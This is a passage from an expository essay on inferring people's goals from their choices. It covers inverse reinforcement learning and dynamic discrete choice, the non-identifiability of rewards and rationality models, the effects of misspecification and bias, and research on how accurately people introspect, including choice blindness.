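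Economists call models of such decisions dynamic discrete choice. Computer scientists developed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, more than a decade later. In a survey of both fields, Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that they largely share three equations. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much next month counts compared with this one. Then:

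1. Q(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of V over the situations that may come next)
2. V(*s*) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(βQ(*s*, *a*))
3. P(*a* in *s*) = exp(βQ(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(βQ(*s*, *a*′))

Each sum runs over all the actions available in situation *s*. Q is the value of an action, including its consequences. The third equation is the Boltzmann model with Q in place of utility. V is the value of being in a situation with its options open. If β is 1 and two actions have Q values of 2 and 1, V is 2.31, which is higher than 2 because the second action will sometimes turn out to be better.

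Q and V depend on each other, so a computer starts with a guess and repeats the first two equations until the numbers stop changing. To estimate the reward function, the researcher does this for one set of attribute weights, compares the predicted behaviour with the real behaviour, adjusts the weights and starts again. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning compares averages. If the model predicts that Ana will spend 30 minutes a day commuting and she spends 20, the computer increases the weight on commuting. The weights that make all the averages match also make her behaviour most probable.

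The two fields explain the randomness in people's choices differently. In dynamic discrete choice, Ana always takes the option that is best for her, and she seems erratic only because she can see things the researcher can't, such as the light in a kitchen. Maximum entropy methods assume she likes varying what she does for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir treat the variation as error and assume that people plan as if they won't make errors later. All three accounts lead to the same formula for a single choice, so researchers can't use such choices to tell which is right.

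Computer scientists mostly want a reward function with which to train a machine, while economists want to predict what people would do under conditions that nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting the effect of a tax cut. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions.

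### What choices never reveal

Even if the rationality model is correct and the data are unlimited, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The simplest example gives each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β = 1, the value of every situation is then zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Future situations therefore don't affect the choice, and the third equation gives back the original probabilities. Like Dewey's function, this reward function can be constructed for anyone, so it doesn't explain why a person chooses as they do.

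Choices can't fully determine the rewards, partly because there are more rewards than independent choice probabilities. A model with 100 situations and three actions in each has 300 rewards but only 200 independent probabilities, because the three probabilities in each situation add up to 1.

Suppose Ana decides each month whether to live in the central or the outer flat next month, and her discount factor γ is 0.9. If we add 9 to her reward whenever she decides on the outer flat and subtract 10 for every month she lives there, her choices stay the same, because a loss of 10 next month counts as a loss of 9 today. Computer scientists call this kind of change to the rewards potential shaping. We therefore can't tell from her choices whether Ana enjoys deciding on the outer flat and then dislikes living in it, or feels neither.

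Choices also don't reveal how rewards depend on chance. If Ana enjoys a month in the outer flat more when the trains run on time, her decision to live there depends only on her average enjoyment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, under the Boltzmann model, this and shaping are the only two ambiguities once we know the discount factor, β and the probabilities of what happens next. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on shaping to more general situations and adds that behaviour doesn't reveal rewards in circumstances that never arise.

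These ambiguities matter little for predicting what Ana will do in the same conditions, but they can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose the landlord of the outer flat starts rejecting half of all applications. The altered reward function still gives Ana 9 points for each application, but she now has only half the chance of losing 10 points later. It therefore predicts that she will apply more often than her true reward function predicts, although the two made the same predictions before.

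To get a single answer, researchers have to make assumptions, and they often fix the reward of one action in every situation. For example, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up on the story at zero in their study of people who read serial fiction. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too, even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Researchers also tend to assume a value for the discount factor because choices alone don't determine it, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes.

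Observing the same person under different conditions is a better solution where possible. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to determine every reward up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. Ana's friend could compare her choices before and after the railway line closes, as long as her goals don't change.

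Inferring what people want from their choices also requires knowing what they believe. Both fields usually assume that people know the true probabilities of what will follow from their actions. In a study of professional tennis, Anderson and colleagues instead assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what the servers believed about their chances. They concluded that mistaken beliefs explained the players' poor choices. This approach works because we can safely guess what a tennis player wants, which we can't do for what Ana wants from a flat.

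### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. Barnes and colleagues used the routes people took on 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters. Each road segment has a reward, usually negative, and the app recommends the route with the highest total. The researchers then tested the recommendations on later trips, counting a route as correct only if it exactly matched the one the traveller took.

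Their baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand to avoid features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. This baseline matched 43 per cent of car trips worldwide, while the estimated reward function matched 50 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, in a smaller set of cities, the match rate rose from 45 to 56 per cent. These are the relative improvements of 16 and 24 per cent that Rawat and Rust cite. They are large for a mature product, but half of car trips still followed a different route from the one the model predicted.

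The most accurate version treats drivers as weighing up all the possible routes for the next ten steps and following the best one after that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, though the version with no ten-step limit was almost as accurate.

It is less clear how much the study shows about what drivers want. The trips come from people who were navigating with the app, so some were presumably just following its suggested routes. The parameters can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the nine test cities, a model that used only general road features, such as distance, surface and speed limit, achieved little more than a third of the full model's improvement for cars. Most of the rest came from giving each road segment its own reward, which can reflect anything about that road that those features omit.

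In Nottingham, for instance, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned to give it a large positive reward. This reward compensates for the map's error and improves the recommendations, but interpreting it as a preference would wrongly imply that people in Nottingham enjoy driving past the gate.

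## Telling a person's goals from their mistakes

Ana's friend tried two values of β on her four choices, 2 and 0.5, and a commute weight of 0.8 came out more probable with both. Both values are positive, so the friend was assuming that Ana tends to take what she likes more. At β = −2, she usually takes what she likes less. If commute weighs 0.8, the chance that she takes type A falls from 0.769 at β = 2 to 0.231 at β = −2. The likelihoods of the two candidate weights swap, so the probability that commute weighs 0.8 falls from 92 to 8 per cent.

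The friend can tell these two candidates apart by watching Ana choose between other flats. If two flats are the same size and only one has a short commute, an Ana with β = −2 and a commute weight of 0.2 takes the short commute 40 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for an Ana with β = 2 and a weight of 0.8. But no choice between flats can distinguish the second Ana, who likes both features and usually takes the better flat, from an Ana who dislikes both short commutes and space, with weights of −0.8 and −0.2, and has a β of −2. The Boltzmann formula depends only on β multiplied by utility, so the two minus signs cancel and both Anas make every possible choice with the same probability.

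Nobody would seriously believe that Ana hates space and keeps choosing it by mistake, yet her choices fit that explanation perfectly. The friend must therefore be rejecting it because of an assumption about people that did not come from her choices.

### Explanations that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general result about this problem. They suppose an observer knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and has to split it into a reward function and a rationality model. A pair fits if the rationality model, applied to the reward function, produces the policy.

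Any reward function can be paired with some rationality model that fits the person's policy. The proof uses a model that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. More observation can't help, because the policy already specifies what the person does in every situation. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which watching a rational person in a second environment can often remove.

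An observer who acts on the wrong reward function may also do a lot of harm. The regret of a plan is the gap between its result and the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It implies that for any plan the friend might follow on Ana's behalf, there is some reward function under which the plan has at least half of the largest possible regret. Without an assumption about Ana's rationality, the friend can't rule out that this reward function is hers.

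Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the problem with a simple machine. The machine presses one button over and over. If somebody else presses a switch, it moves to a second button, and if they press the switch again, it goes back. Three reward functions seem natural:

- The machine wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides it, as coercive brain surgery might override a person.
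- It wants to press the second button, and the switch frees it from a constraint, such as an annoying social obligation.
- It wants whichever button it is pressing, and the switch changes what it enjoys.

We know everything about how this machine works, and we still can't say which description is right. One commenter on the essay replied that the machine has no values at all, any more than a pen that stops writing when someone clicks the top. That seems correct for the machine, but Armstrong answered that many human values, especially ones we have not thought about much, behave similarly, since influences that may or may not be relevant push them back and forth. Suppose Ana starts choosing quiet flats away from the centre after starting a medication. The drug may have overridden what she wants, relieved an anxiety that kept her in the centre, or changed her tastes. A complete record of her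 choices before and after would be consistent with all three explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct from any policy:

- **Perfectly rational:** Much as in Dewey's construction, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest reward.
- **Perfectly anti-rational:** The person gets −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest reward.
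- **Indifferent:** Every action has a reward of zero, and the person follows their policy anyway.

If Ana misreads an advertisement and rents the wrong flat, this still counts as a success for her under the perfectly rational pair. Under the anti-rational pair, she gets exactly what she doesn't want, and under the indifferent pair, it makes no difference to her.

Someone who only wants to predict Ana's choices doesn't need to tell her goals from her mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists' reduced-form models and computer scientists' imitation learning summarise behaviour without inferring preferences, so neither has to assume that people are rational.

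### Why simplicity does not exclude them

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that this doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs:

1. Take the shortest program that produces any pair that fits, and let its length be *K* bits.
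2. Add an instruction to apply the rationality model to the reward function. The program now produces the person's policy.
3. Add an instruction to turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy selects.

Each degenerate pair therefore needs at most *K* bits plus a few short instructions, which are the same for everyone. The argument assumes a programming language that can express these instructions briefly. Somebody could invent a language in which the pair we consider correct has the code "0" and every other pair has a very long code, but they would have to know the correct pair first.

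Penalising slow programs doesn't help much either, because the perfectly rational pair need not be slow. A program can recognise the form of its reward function and run the policy just once, instead of once for each available action to find the one with a reward of 1. Another proposal is to require the rationality model and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the perfectly rational pair in the rest.

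The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a reasonable pair, one that agrees with human judgements about which choices are mistakes, is longer than these. They argue that a reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of information about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person. They add that people have tried for centuries to find a simple method of separating goals from errors and have failed.

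These arguments are weaker than the proof. A reasonable pair is surely complicated, but so is any program that reproduces a person's behaviour. If people do act by working out roughly what serves their goals and making certain errors along the way, a program that does the same may be the shortest one that produces their policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would need that program plus the extra instructions. Even a small difference can matter, because each additional bit usually halves the prior probability, so 20 extra bits make a pair about a million times less likely. Physics also has degenerate theories, such as one whose only law is a list of everything that ever happens, but few physicists see this as a reason to stop preferring simple theories.

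This reply doesn't rule out an Ana who hates space and reliably picks it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if a reward function and a rationality model together fit a person's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits and has a similar length. This holds even when the original pair is reasonable. In Ana's case, "takes the higher score" is no shorter than "takes the lower score", and "size minus commute" is no shorter than "commute minus size". A preference for simplicity therefore gives the friend little or no reason to choose between opposite accounts of everything Ana wants.

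### What people assume about each other

People distinguish each other's goals from their mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Anyone who heard that Ana had misread the advertisement would say that she had made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about each other's goals and errors that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions.

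People agree about which choices are mistakes only in clear cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's pair of choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. A modeller who asked people which of their choices were mistakes would get answers that depended on their culture and on what they had just heard.

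A weaker assumption is that people learn. In a comment on the essay about the button machine, one reader imagines a toddler choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the child eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child always takes the cupcake and smiles. If people come to choose what they prefer, we can infer that the child prefers the cupcake without assuming that the first choice was rational. The assumption also excludes the anti-rational Ana, who never learns.

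*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) works out how much we can infer from this assumption. It considers "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall compared with the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. In general, their behaviour reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how they rank the others. If we assume instead that the learner follows the Boltzmann model, we can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often each situation occurs. But a perfect Boltzmann learner would have to know the exact value of every action, and the paper concedes that people with limited rationality don't behave this way. Learning also helps less with decisions people rarely make, such as choosing a flat, than with ones they may face often, such as the child's choice about the cupcake.

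Researchers who fit models to data usually assume a fixed list of possible errors. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates language models' preferences in repeated games together with how precisely they choose, how much they repeat themselves, how often they look only one step ahead and how often they lapse. An advantage of estimating these together is that the estimated preferences reflect uncertainty about the errors. This can work because the list is short. If the list also included a rationality model that reversed every preference, a set of preferences and its opposite would fit the data equally well.

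Some of these assumptions are about facts we can test, such as how much Ana can remember or whether she understood the lease. Others are partly value judgements. In the social security experiment, we could still claim that people were rational if we said that they enjoy paying a price close to their own number. We call their behaviour a bias instead, partly because we see no reason why anyone should care about that. It is harder to judge whether the tastes Ana acquires from her medication count as her own goals. A doctor can find out what the drug does to her, but the friend still has to decide whether to choose a flat for her old tastes or her new ones.

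### Evidence about how someone decides

So far the friend has used only behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the details of someone's reasoning would reveal more. Alice and Bob are playing poker, and Alice has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only with the last two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may love Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he is probably ahead. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

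If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Her action alone doesn't distinguish the two. But reading the code would only help if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would have to contain the assumptions that the friend is missing.

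This is too pessimistic if it means brain research can't help at all. If researchers found that Alice looked only at the cards and that nothing about Bob affected her calls, they would have good evidence that she was playing for money. They would still be assuming that what she attends to is connected with what she wants, but that is easier to accept than a complete theory of her errors. What Alice says about her feelings is also evidence, if we assume that she is honest and knows what she feels.

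Evidence about a person's limits helps less in ruling out reversed goals. Tests of Ana's memory can exclude rationality models that require her to remember 40 flats. But always picking the worse flat takes the same abilities as always picking the better one, because she has to work out which is which in both cases. To exclude reversed goals, we need an assumption about how her way of choosing arose, such as that experience or evolution shaped it to serve her goals. Resource-rational analysis makes an assumption of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann object that if evolution did the shaping, the method assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not. The objection is weaker for procedures that people learn from experience, because a person's own goals can determine what counts as success.

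### What a wrong rationality model costs

Even after the friend has rejected the degenerate pairs, the rationality model will be wrong in some respects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is how large an error a given misspecification causes in the conclusion.

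*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) identifies exactly which misspecifications the Boltzmann model tolerates under two standards for the inferred reward function. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random.

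| How the person differs from the assumed Boltzmann model | Right best policies? | Right ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the Boltzmann model with a different positive β | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| They take the best action most often, but don't follow the Boltzmann model | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| In some situation, the best action is not the one they take most often | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
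| They have a different discount factor | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Their actions have different consequences from those assumed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

To see how the two standards differ, suppose Ana chooses between three flats many times. She takes the best one 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 10 per cent, and the worst 30 per cent because it has beautiful photographs. A friend who uses the Boltzmann model will correctly infer which flat is best for her. But the friend will also rank the worst flat above the second-best, and so will choose badly for her if the best one is no longer available. The common assumption that people always choose optimally is even more fragile, because it is not robust to any misspecification.

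These theorems assume unlimited data and a finite number of situations. In them, "not guaranteed" means that the friend goes wrong for at least one reward function, which may be an unusual one. A tiny error in the inferred reward function also counts as much as a huge one.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error. Their scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that under the Boltzmann model, or any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, an arbitrarily small mistake about someone's policy can cause an error close to 1. If β is 1 and Ana likes one flat only 0.001 more than another, she takes it 50.025 per cent of the time. If her preference were reversed, she would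 take it 49.975 per cent of the time, so misjudging the frequency by a twentieth of a percentage point is enough to reverse the friend's conclusion. This hardly matters if Ana is almost indifferent, but the same mistake could be serious for people who care a great deal and choose very unreliably, because they also split their choices almost evenly.

A wrong discount factor can cause an error of about a half on this scale, however slightly wrong it is. Suppose Ana's true discount factor is 0.9 and her friend believes it is 0.899. The friend considers a reward function that gives Ana 8,990 each time she decides on the outer flat and takes away 10,000 for the month she then lives there. The two amounts cancel under the friend's discount factor, because 0.899 × 10,000 = 8,990, so adding them to any other reward function doesn't change the choices the friend predicts. Under Ana's true discount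 factor, the later loss is worth 9,000 in today's terms, so the addition amounts to a dislike of 10 for the outer flat. If her other preferences are small in comparison, the friend can be seriously wrong about what she wants. Wrong assumptions about the consequences of her actions can cause similar errors.

The example needs two enormous rewards that almost cancel, which few people would find plausible. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions in advance might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function isn't excluded too. Their results are a good reason to distrust an inferred reward function that hasn't been checked in other ways, but they don't establish how large the errors usually are. Discounting remains a practical worry because estimates of how much people discount vary widely. Many studies also suggest that people discount steeply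 at first and more slowly later, which no single discount factor can describe.

### When a known bias makes inference easier

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulations to measure the errors in estimated reward functions in particular cases. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function and compare it with the estimate. To infer what real participants wanted, they would have needed the assumptions about people's mistakes that they were trying to test.

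The simulated agents moved around small artificial worlds, with 64 possible reward functions in one set of experiments. Some agents were myopic, while others were too optimistic, overestimated their control over chance events, made Boltzmann errors, or had one of several other biases. An observer watched each agent for up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to infer its reward function.

An observer that wrongly assumed a biased agent followed the Boltzmann model often did so poorly that it would have been better off keeping its prior. For example, Ana looked only two years ahead when she took her flat and ignored the later rent increase. A friend who believes that she plans five years ahead will conclude that she hardly minds the increase, and each further choice of this kind will make the friend more confident of this. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the Boltzmann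 model is safe only if people take the best action most often, and a myopic person may regularly take a worse one.

An observer who knew an agent's bias did much better. Every type of bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some strength at which the biased agent revealed more about its reward function than a perfectly rational agent did. In one small grid world, a rational agent always went to the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or nothing. A myopic agent couldn't see far enough to reach for the larger one, so it went to the smaller one if that was worth anything, which revealed whether the smaller reward had any value.

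Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour gave the observer about half of the information needed to identify their reward function. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead gave almost none, because they merged between two cars whatever their reward function was.

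Random errors can also be informative. If Ana were perfectly rational, she would take the central flat whenever her attribute weight *c* was above two-thirds, so her friend couldn't tell a *c* of 0.7 from a *c* of 2. If she instead follows the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, she takes the central flat 52 per cent of the time when *c* is 0.7 and 98 per cent of the time when *c* is 2, so her friend can estimate *c* from how often she errs.

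All this depends on knowing the bias, and in the simulations the observer knew it because the researchers had built it in. But a rough idea of the bias was often enough, which is encouraging for the study of real people. An observer who knew the type of an agent's bias but not its strength usually did better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model. So did an observer who knew that the agent was myopic but assumed the wrong form of myopia.

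### Revealing a bias by intervening

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can tell from behaviour that someone is biased at all. They study people who learn from experience but perceive it inaccurately.

Suppose Ana chooses between two bus lines every morning, and her friend sees which one she takes but not whether it is on time. One line is on time 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Ana always notices when a bus is late, but she remembers a quarter of the punctual buses as late, so the lines seem to her to be on time 60 and 30 per cent of the time. In another town, Ben perceives everything correctly and chooses between lines that really are on time 60 and 30 per cent of the time. If Ana and Ben start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, their experiences and choices will follow the same pattern, so the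 friend can't tell from Ana's choices whether she is biased, however long the friend watches.

Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of options with two possible outcomes, good or bad. The user perceives a good outcome as good with probability *u* and a bad outcome as good with probability *v*, and these probabilities never change. An option that turns out well with probability μ then seems to turn out well with probability

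ν = *u*μ + *v*(1 − μ)

so the biased user behaves exactly like an unbiased one whose options have success rates of ν. The proof assumes that people choose by Thompson sampling. Each time, they draw a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs, then take the option with the highest draw. In simulations, classifiers that saw only the users' choices identified the biased ones 50 per cent of the time, no better than by tossing a coin.

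The result applies to an observer who doesn't know how the options really perform. Ana's friend could tell her from Ben by looking up the bus company's punctuality records. The bias also may not matter much for some purposes. If *u* is greater than *v*, as it is for Ana, the formula keeps the options in the right order, so with enough experience she still settles on the more punctual line. If *v* is greater than *u*, the order is reversed. Someone who perceived every late bus as punctual and every punctual bus as late would settle on the worse line, and would look like an unbiased person in a town where the other line was better. This is the same ambiguity as between β = 2 and β = −2.

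Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what a person already believes. Biechy and colleagues study a version in which users always notice good outcomes but tend to mistake bad ones for good, and this tendency grows with their confidence in the option. They prove that, under certain conditions on initial beliefs, such a user has some chance of choosing a worse option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices.

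An observer can expose this bias by making the favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user notices and switches to another option, while a biased user explains the failures away and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for any error rate we accept, a finite number of failures is enough to tell the two apart from the next choice alone. The theorem requires both users to start the test with the same beliefs. They must also be confident enough in the option, and the bias strong enough, that the biased user is unlikely to notice any of the failures.

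In simulations, 16 forced failures were enough to identify about 95 per cent of users correctly if both kinds of user were equally common. A gentler version, in which users chose freely and the observer intervened only when they took the option in question, needed 27 rounds. But the biased users were extreme. With the settings Biechy and colleagues report, a biased user has less than one chance in 3,000 of noticing the first failure. The two kinds of user become harder to tell apart as the bias gets weaker, and most people's confirmation bias is presumably much weaker than this.

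The test can also fail completely for a fixed bias. Ana and Ben both always notice late buses, so making buses late affects them in the same way and an observer learns nothing from it. Biechy and colleagues prove that the test fails in this way for every fixed bias in which the user never mistakes a bad outcome for a good one. They leave open which interventions would work for other fixed biases, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

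Someone can stay with a failing option without being biased. If Ana knows that roadworks are delaying her usual bus this week, she is right to ignore the delays when judging its normal punctuality. Biechy and colleagues did not test their method on people, and they consider 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use. They also think researchers should never fabricate outcomes, and recommend low-stakes tests in which people consent and can check the evidence against their beliefs. For example, Ana's friend could show her the punctuality records and see whether she changes buses.

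## How accurately people report their own goals

Ana's friend could also ask her what she wants. Her answer is useful only if she is honest and knows what she wants. To test whether people know what they want, psychologists need independent evidence about why a person made a choice, to compare with the person's own explanation.

### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned the pair's position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

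In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. The related answer here was Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. But students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

People also reported influences that didn't exist. In a third experiment, 152 students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, and some read a version that left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

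Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own actions and feelings by judging which causes are plausible, using general theories they often get from their culture. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only be applying the theory that people enjoy parties when they like the guests.

Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a woman's application for a job as a counsellor. The versions differed in five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers, who never saw the application, guessed how details of this kind would affect such ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

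| Quality | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were right about what had affected their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, a quality for which their culture has a clear theory, but wrong about what had affected their ratings of the other three qualities. For all four, they gave much the same answers as people who had not read the application. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

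### Objections to the early experiments

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises their review of earlier research as selective and argues that their data do not hold up when checked for demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answers they think the experimenter expects.

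Some of the explanations may also have been correct. If the word pairs raised the frequency of an answer from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it anyway. A student who said she answered "Tide" because her mother used it may have been one of them.

Another weakness of the comparison with observers is that it used averages, which hide what individuals know about themselves. Suppose Ana gives her commute a weight of 0.8, Ben gives his a weight of 0.2, and both know this about themselves. Their average report is 0.5. An observer who guesses 0.5 for everybody matches that average exactly but is wrong about both of them.

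The main problem with using these experiments to model someone's goals is that they mostly tested something other than whether people know their goals. The stockings were identical, and nobody wants a pair because it is on the right, so the effect of position belongs in the rationality model rather than the utility function. People who overlook that effect have missed a quirk in how they choose, not misjudged what they value. In discussing the party, Nisbett and Wilson even allow the man to check privately that his worst enemies were not there, so they assume that he knows whom he dislikes.

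A 1967 study they reviewed is closer to the subject of goals. People who were afraid of snakes heard sounds they believed were their own heartbeats. The sounds sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds meant nothing, but they didn't report being less afraid. If their fear had decreased, they were unable to report it.

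In a 1973 study, students discussed whether to bus schoolchildren to other districts for racial integration. One member of each group secretly worked for the researchers and argued against the others. Most of the students who had supported busing changed sides, and on average they then recalled having opposed it all along. Similarly, if a colleague's complaints about the trains made Ana dislike commuting more, she might tell her friend that she had always hated it. Her friend would learn her present preference but could misinterpret her earlier choices, because she would be wrong about how she used to feel.

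### Explaining a choice nobody made

In the experiments with stockings and detergents, researchers could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but seldom that a particular person's explanation was. Choice blindness experiments can show that an individual's explanation is wrong. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues presented these experiments as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they thought no other research programme had taken up.

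In the first published experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26 per cent.

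Participants justified the swapped photographs with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features can't have been their original reasons. Others described the face they had originally chosen. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

These results show that people can fluently explain a choice they never made. The results are weaker evidence that people don't know their own preferences. The researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many participants may have been nearly indifferent and had little reason to object to the other face. Whether someone objects also depends on more than what they want. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report that people confidently rejected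 outcomes they had wanted when those outcomes followed an incorrect action.

Two later experiments suggest that people's original preferences largely survive a swap. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate 20 faces from 1 to 10 for how sympathetic they looked. The researchers then changed three of each person's ratings by three points before asking for explanations. Participants noticed 40.5 per cent of these changes. When the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the original ones, participants gave the altered rating in about 3 per cent of cases and came within a point of their original rating in about 85 per cent.

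Participants who had missed a change recalled their exact rating 43 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had noticed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them may have judged the faces again instead of remembering, but their answers were still close to their original ratings, with a slight drift towards the altered ones.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with faces on a computer, testing 32 people in Singapore. Later the same day, participants rated every face separately. On average, they still found the faces they had chosen more attractive than those they had rejected, but the gap was smaller where the computer had swapped the two. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the swaps no longer made any difference.

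### Noticing without saying so

Most choice blindness experiments count a swap as noticed only if the participant mentions it. In the experiment by Taya and colleagues, participants mentioned 17 per cent of the swaps at the time. But once the researchers had asked whether there had been any problems with the task, 75 per cent of participants had mentioned at least one swap.

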